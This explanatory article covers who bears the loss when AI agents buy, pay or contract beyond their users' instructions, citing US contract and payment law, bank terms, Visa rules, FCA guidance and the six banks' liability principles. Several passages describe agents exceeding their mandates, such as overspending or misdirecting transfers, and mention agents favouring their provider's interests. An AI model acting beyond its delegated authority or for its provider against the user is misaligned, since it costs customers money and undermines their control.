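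At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers could afford this for small purchases. If a customer pays $20 a month for an agent that makes 20 purchases a month, and one purchase in 1,000 exceeds her instructions by an average of $100, the provider's expected loss is $2 a month. If the agent also made one $50,000 transfer a month and sent one in 1,000 to the wrong place, the expected loss would rise by $50, more than the subscription. The provider would have to charge more, refuse large transfers or buy insurance.

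### How an agent can sign a contract

Payment rules often apply too late for purchasing, because a contract can exist weeks before any money moves. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The act's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without human review, from a reordering script to a language model.

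The agent has no legal duties. The law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it, so neither side can get out of an agreement merely because software made it.

Section 10 of the same act offers relief for some mistakes, mostly to people dealing with someone else's automated system. A person who types 100 instead of 10 in an order can withdraw if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report the mistake promptly, return or dispose of the goods as the seller reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. The section gives no equivalent right to a company whose own agent makes the mistake.

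That company must rely on the general law of mistake, so it usually has to show that the supplier knew or should have known about the error. A sales clerk might notice that a factory ordering 4,000 bearings had never ordered more than 400, but software that accepts orders automatically has no knowledge in the ordinary sense.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract with the trader. Most of the judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same prices in the same way, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may not be able to predict what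 it will offer or accept.

A factory can reduce this risk by agreeing in its contracts with suppliers that, for example, no order for more than 800 bearings binds it until a named employee confirms the order. The limit protects the factory much better if the supplier knows about it. If only the agent's developer knows, the supplier may still be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

### Banks that make customers responsible

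In October and November 2026, several large American financial firms changed their terms or tightened access for agents that use customers' logins. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab chose to block these agents, while Wells Fargo put the risk on the customer.

| Company | What its terms or policy provide |
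|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Customers use agents at their own risk, and their agents' transactions count as authorised |
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents may log in; from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citigroup | No outside agents may log in; a new section covers customers' responsibility for agents acting for them |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week |

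Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* is worded more cautiously, saying the bank "may" treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block some tools. In the notice introducing its new section, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside agents.

When a bank bans agents and also makes customers responsible for what agents do, the liability clause covers the agents that the bank fails to recognise and block.

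For consumer bank transfers, these clauses change less than they appear to. Regulation E already makes a customer liable for transfers made by someone she gave her login to, and the law behind it bars banks from making her waive her rights. A bank therefore can't use such a clause to hold her liable for transfers made by a criminal's software with a stolen password, or by an agent after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers. The National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by replacing the customer's login details.

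Banks have commercial reasons to keep agents out as well. According to the article, checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn $10 a year in checking, compared with at least $330 elsewhere. An agent that automatically moved spare cash to these alternatives would benefit the customer but deprive the bank of cheap funding. One estimate in the article is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security problem is also real, because an agent that uses the customer's login leaves no separate record of what it did.

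Visa puts more of the burden on the companies that provide agents. According to Mondaq's article, Visa's rules require a provider to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Complying probably protects the provider from Visa's penalties, but not from a lawsuit by a customer whose agent overspent. The records would be important evidence in such a lawsuit and could help either side.

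### What British supervisors require now

British firms that use agents must mostly follow the same rules as before. The Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and senior managers remain personally accountable for the areas they run. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA and three other regulators confirmed in a joint statement on 30 October that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. A firm also remains responsible for an agent it buys from a supplier.

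On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in using AI. The guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA's data chief, Jessica Rusu, said firms' reports of major incidents must include significant AI failures and near-misses. If supervisors apply this requirement to payments that controls stopped just in time, the reports could begin to fill the gap left by public incident lists.

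The same day, the FCA announced that it would develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies. The framework will cover who an agent is, what its principal has authorised, who is accountable, and how the agent executes transactions. It does not exist yet, so it places no requirements on firms. In March, the FCA had already committed to considering whether payment rules need to change for agents (Payment Expert, 2026), and it is working with the Treasury on the wider reform of those rules.

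In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology companies as well as financial firms. A company that calls itself a technology provider still needs authorisation if its agent provides payment services, gives financial advice or arranges credit. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, banks should work out how to recognise a customer's agent and check what it is allowed to do, and should consider whether to accept its payments.

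Existing law seems to affect what companies offer. Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on the day of the FCA's statement. The UK version can make online purchases but, unlike the American version, can't see users' bank balances or investments. Meta wants to add banking connections after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs, according to Seers in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*.

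### What American authorities have done

American authorities have published less on agents specifically. The closest thing to a national rule on access is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's open banking rule of October 2024, which required banks to let customers share their account data with authorised third parties through a secure connection. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date passed in April 2026 without effect.

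The bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. The answers could determine whether an agent has a right to see the customer's account, but not whether it may move money from it.

Congress has discussed the subject but has not settled it. *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers at a House committee hearing in September questioned the stablecoin company Circle about identity checks for software that starts transactions. Bank executives have discussed the growth of agent transactions with the Federal Reserve, and regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Courts may settle these questions first,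 since lawyers expect agents to test existing consumer protection law, according to Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026).

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulations E and Z, Article 4A | Binding; written before AI agents |
| UK payment rules and the Consumer Duty | Binding; written before AI agents |
| FCA's October examples of good practice | Guidance that adds no new expectations |
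| FCA's framework for agentic finance | Planned |
| Revised US open banking rule | Under review; courts have blocked enforcement of the 2024 version |
| FSB's sound practices | International guidance that doesn't bind firms |
| Six banks' principles for agent purchases | Voluntary |

### Whether agents need their own rules

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, argued against new rules in its *Response to call for views* (2025). It wants regulators to explore with industry how existing frameworks apply to agents. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the financial system, gave a related reason in November, arguing that agents are only a new case of the old principal-agent problem. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that his priority was to use the regulator's existing powers.

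This position has practical advantages. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm applies to any technology, whereas a rule written for today's agents might be out of date before it took effect. There is also little experience to base new rules on. In a survey of British firms that the FCA and the Bank of England published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

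Others doubt that the existing rules are enough. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes remarks from the Bank of England that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and authorisation for payments. According to Addleshaw Goddard, Mills recommended that each agent have a distinct, verifiable identity and authority that customers can limit and withdraw. He also warned that separate private standards might not work with each other. Views differ somewhat even within the FCA. In April, Rusu (2026) argued in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that agentic commerce demands "a fundamentally new approach".

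Much of the disagreement comes from treating two problems as one. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) separates holding firms accountable for agents they deploy from finding out whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Existing duties handle the first problem fairly well. If a bank's own agent sends payments to the wrong accounts, the bank is responsible, just as it would be for faulty software or a careless clerk.

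A general duty of care doesn't specify which format ten thousand shops and hundreds of banks should use for a mandate, or whose signature they should trust. Without that agreement, a bank may want to honour a customer's $500 spending limit and still have no reliable way to see it. Common technical standards could set the format and the trusted signatures without legislation, but only legislators, regulators, courts or contracts can settle who pays when an agent exceeds a valid mandate.

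The six banks' principles of September 2026 cover transparency, safety, privacy, choice and the ability of different systems to work together. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the banks' proposal that liability should reflect where the risk or error entered, and that everyone involved should take part in resolving disputes. If the customer typed $1,500 by mistake, she would pay for the sofa. If the agent misread $500 as $1,500, its provider would pay, and if the bank ignored a signed limit, the bank would.

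Holding each company liable for the errors that began with it is fairer than making the customer responsible for everything, and it gives each company a reason to fix its own errors. But it requires records that show where the error began, and the agent's provider may hold most of them. The customer could also wait months for a refund while three companies blame each other. A rule that someone must refund her first and recover the money afterwards, as with unauthorised payments in the UK, would prevent that wait. The six banks' principles have no timetable, and the banks plan a further paper on putting them into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

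According to the National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, the American law professor Mark Bartholomew would also require independent audits, an off switch and protection against agents that favour their provider's interests. He suggests that new rules could expire unless legislators renew them, which would partly address the concern that they will become outdated.

### Purchasing and freight

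Nearly all of these proposals concern consumers or financial firms. No regulator like the FCA supervises a factory's purchasing agent, requires limits on its orders or asks for reports of near-misses. If the agent orders too many bearings, the factory and its supplier have only their contract and the courts to resolve any dispute.

Large listed American companies must maintain internal controls over financial reporting, which outside auditors test. Those controls are meant to keep the accounts accurate, and a company can accurately record an order that was a mistake. Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, and few mistaken orders are that large.

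American freight brokers must register with a federal agency and provide $75,000 of financial security, which carriers can claim against if a broker doesn't pay them. The agency does not test a broker's pricing software before the broker uses it. If a broker's AI agent quotes too low a price, the broker's customers may be the first to notice, and they have little reason to report it.
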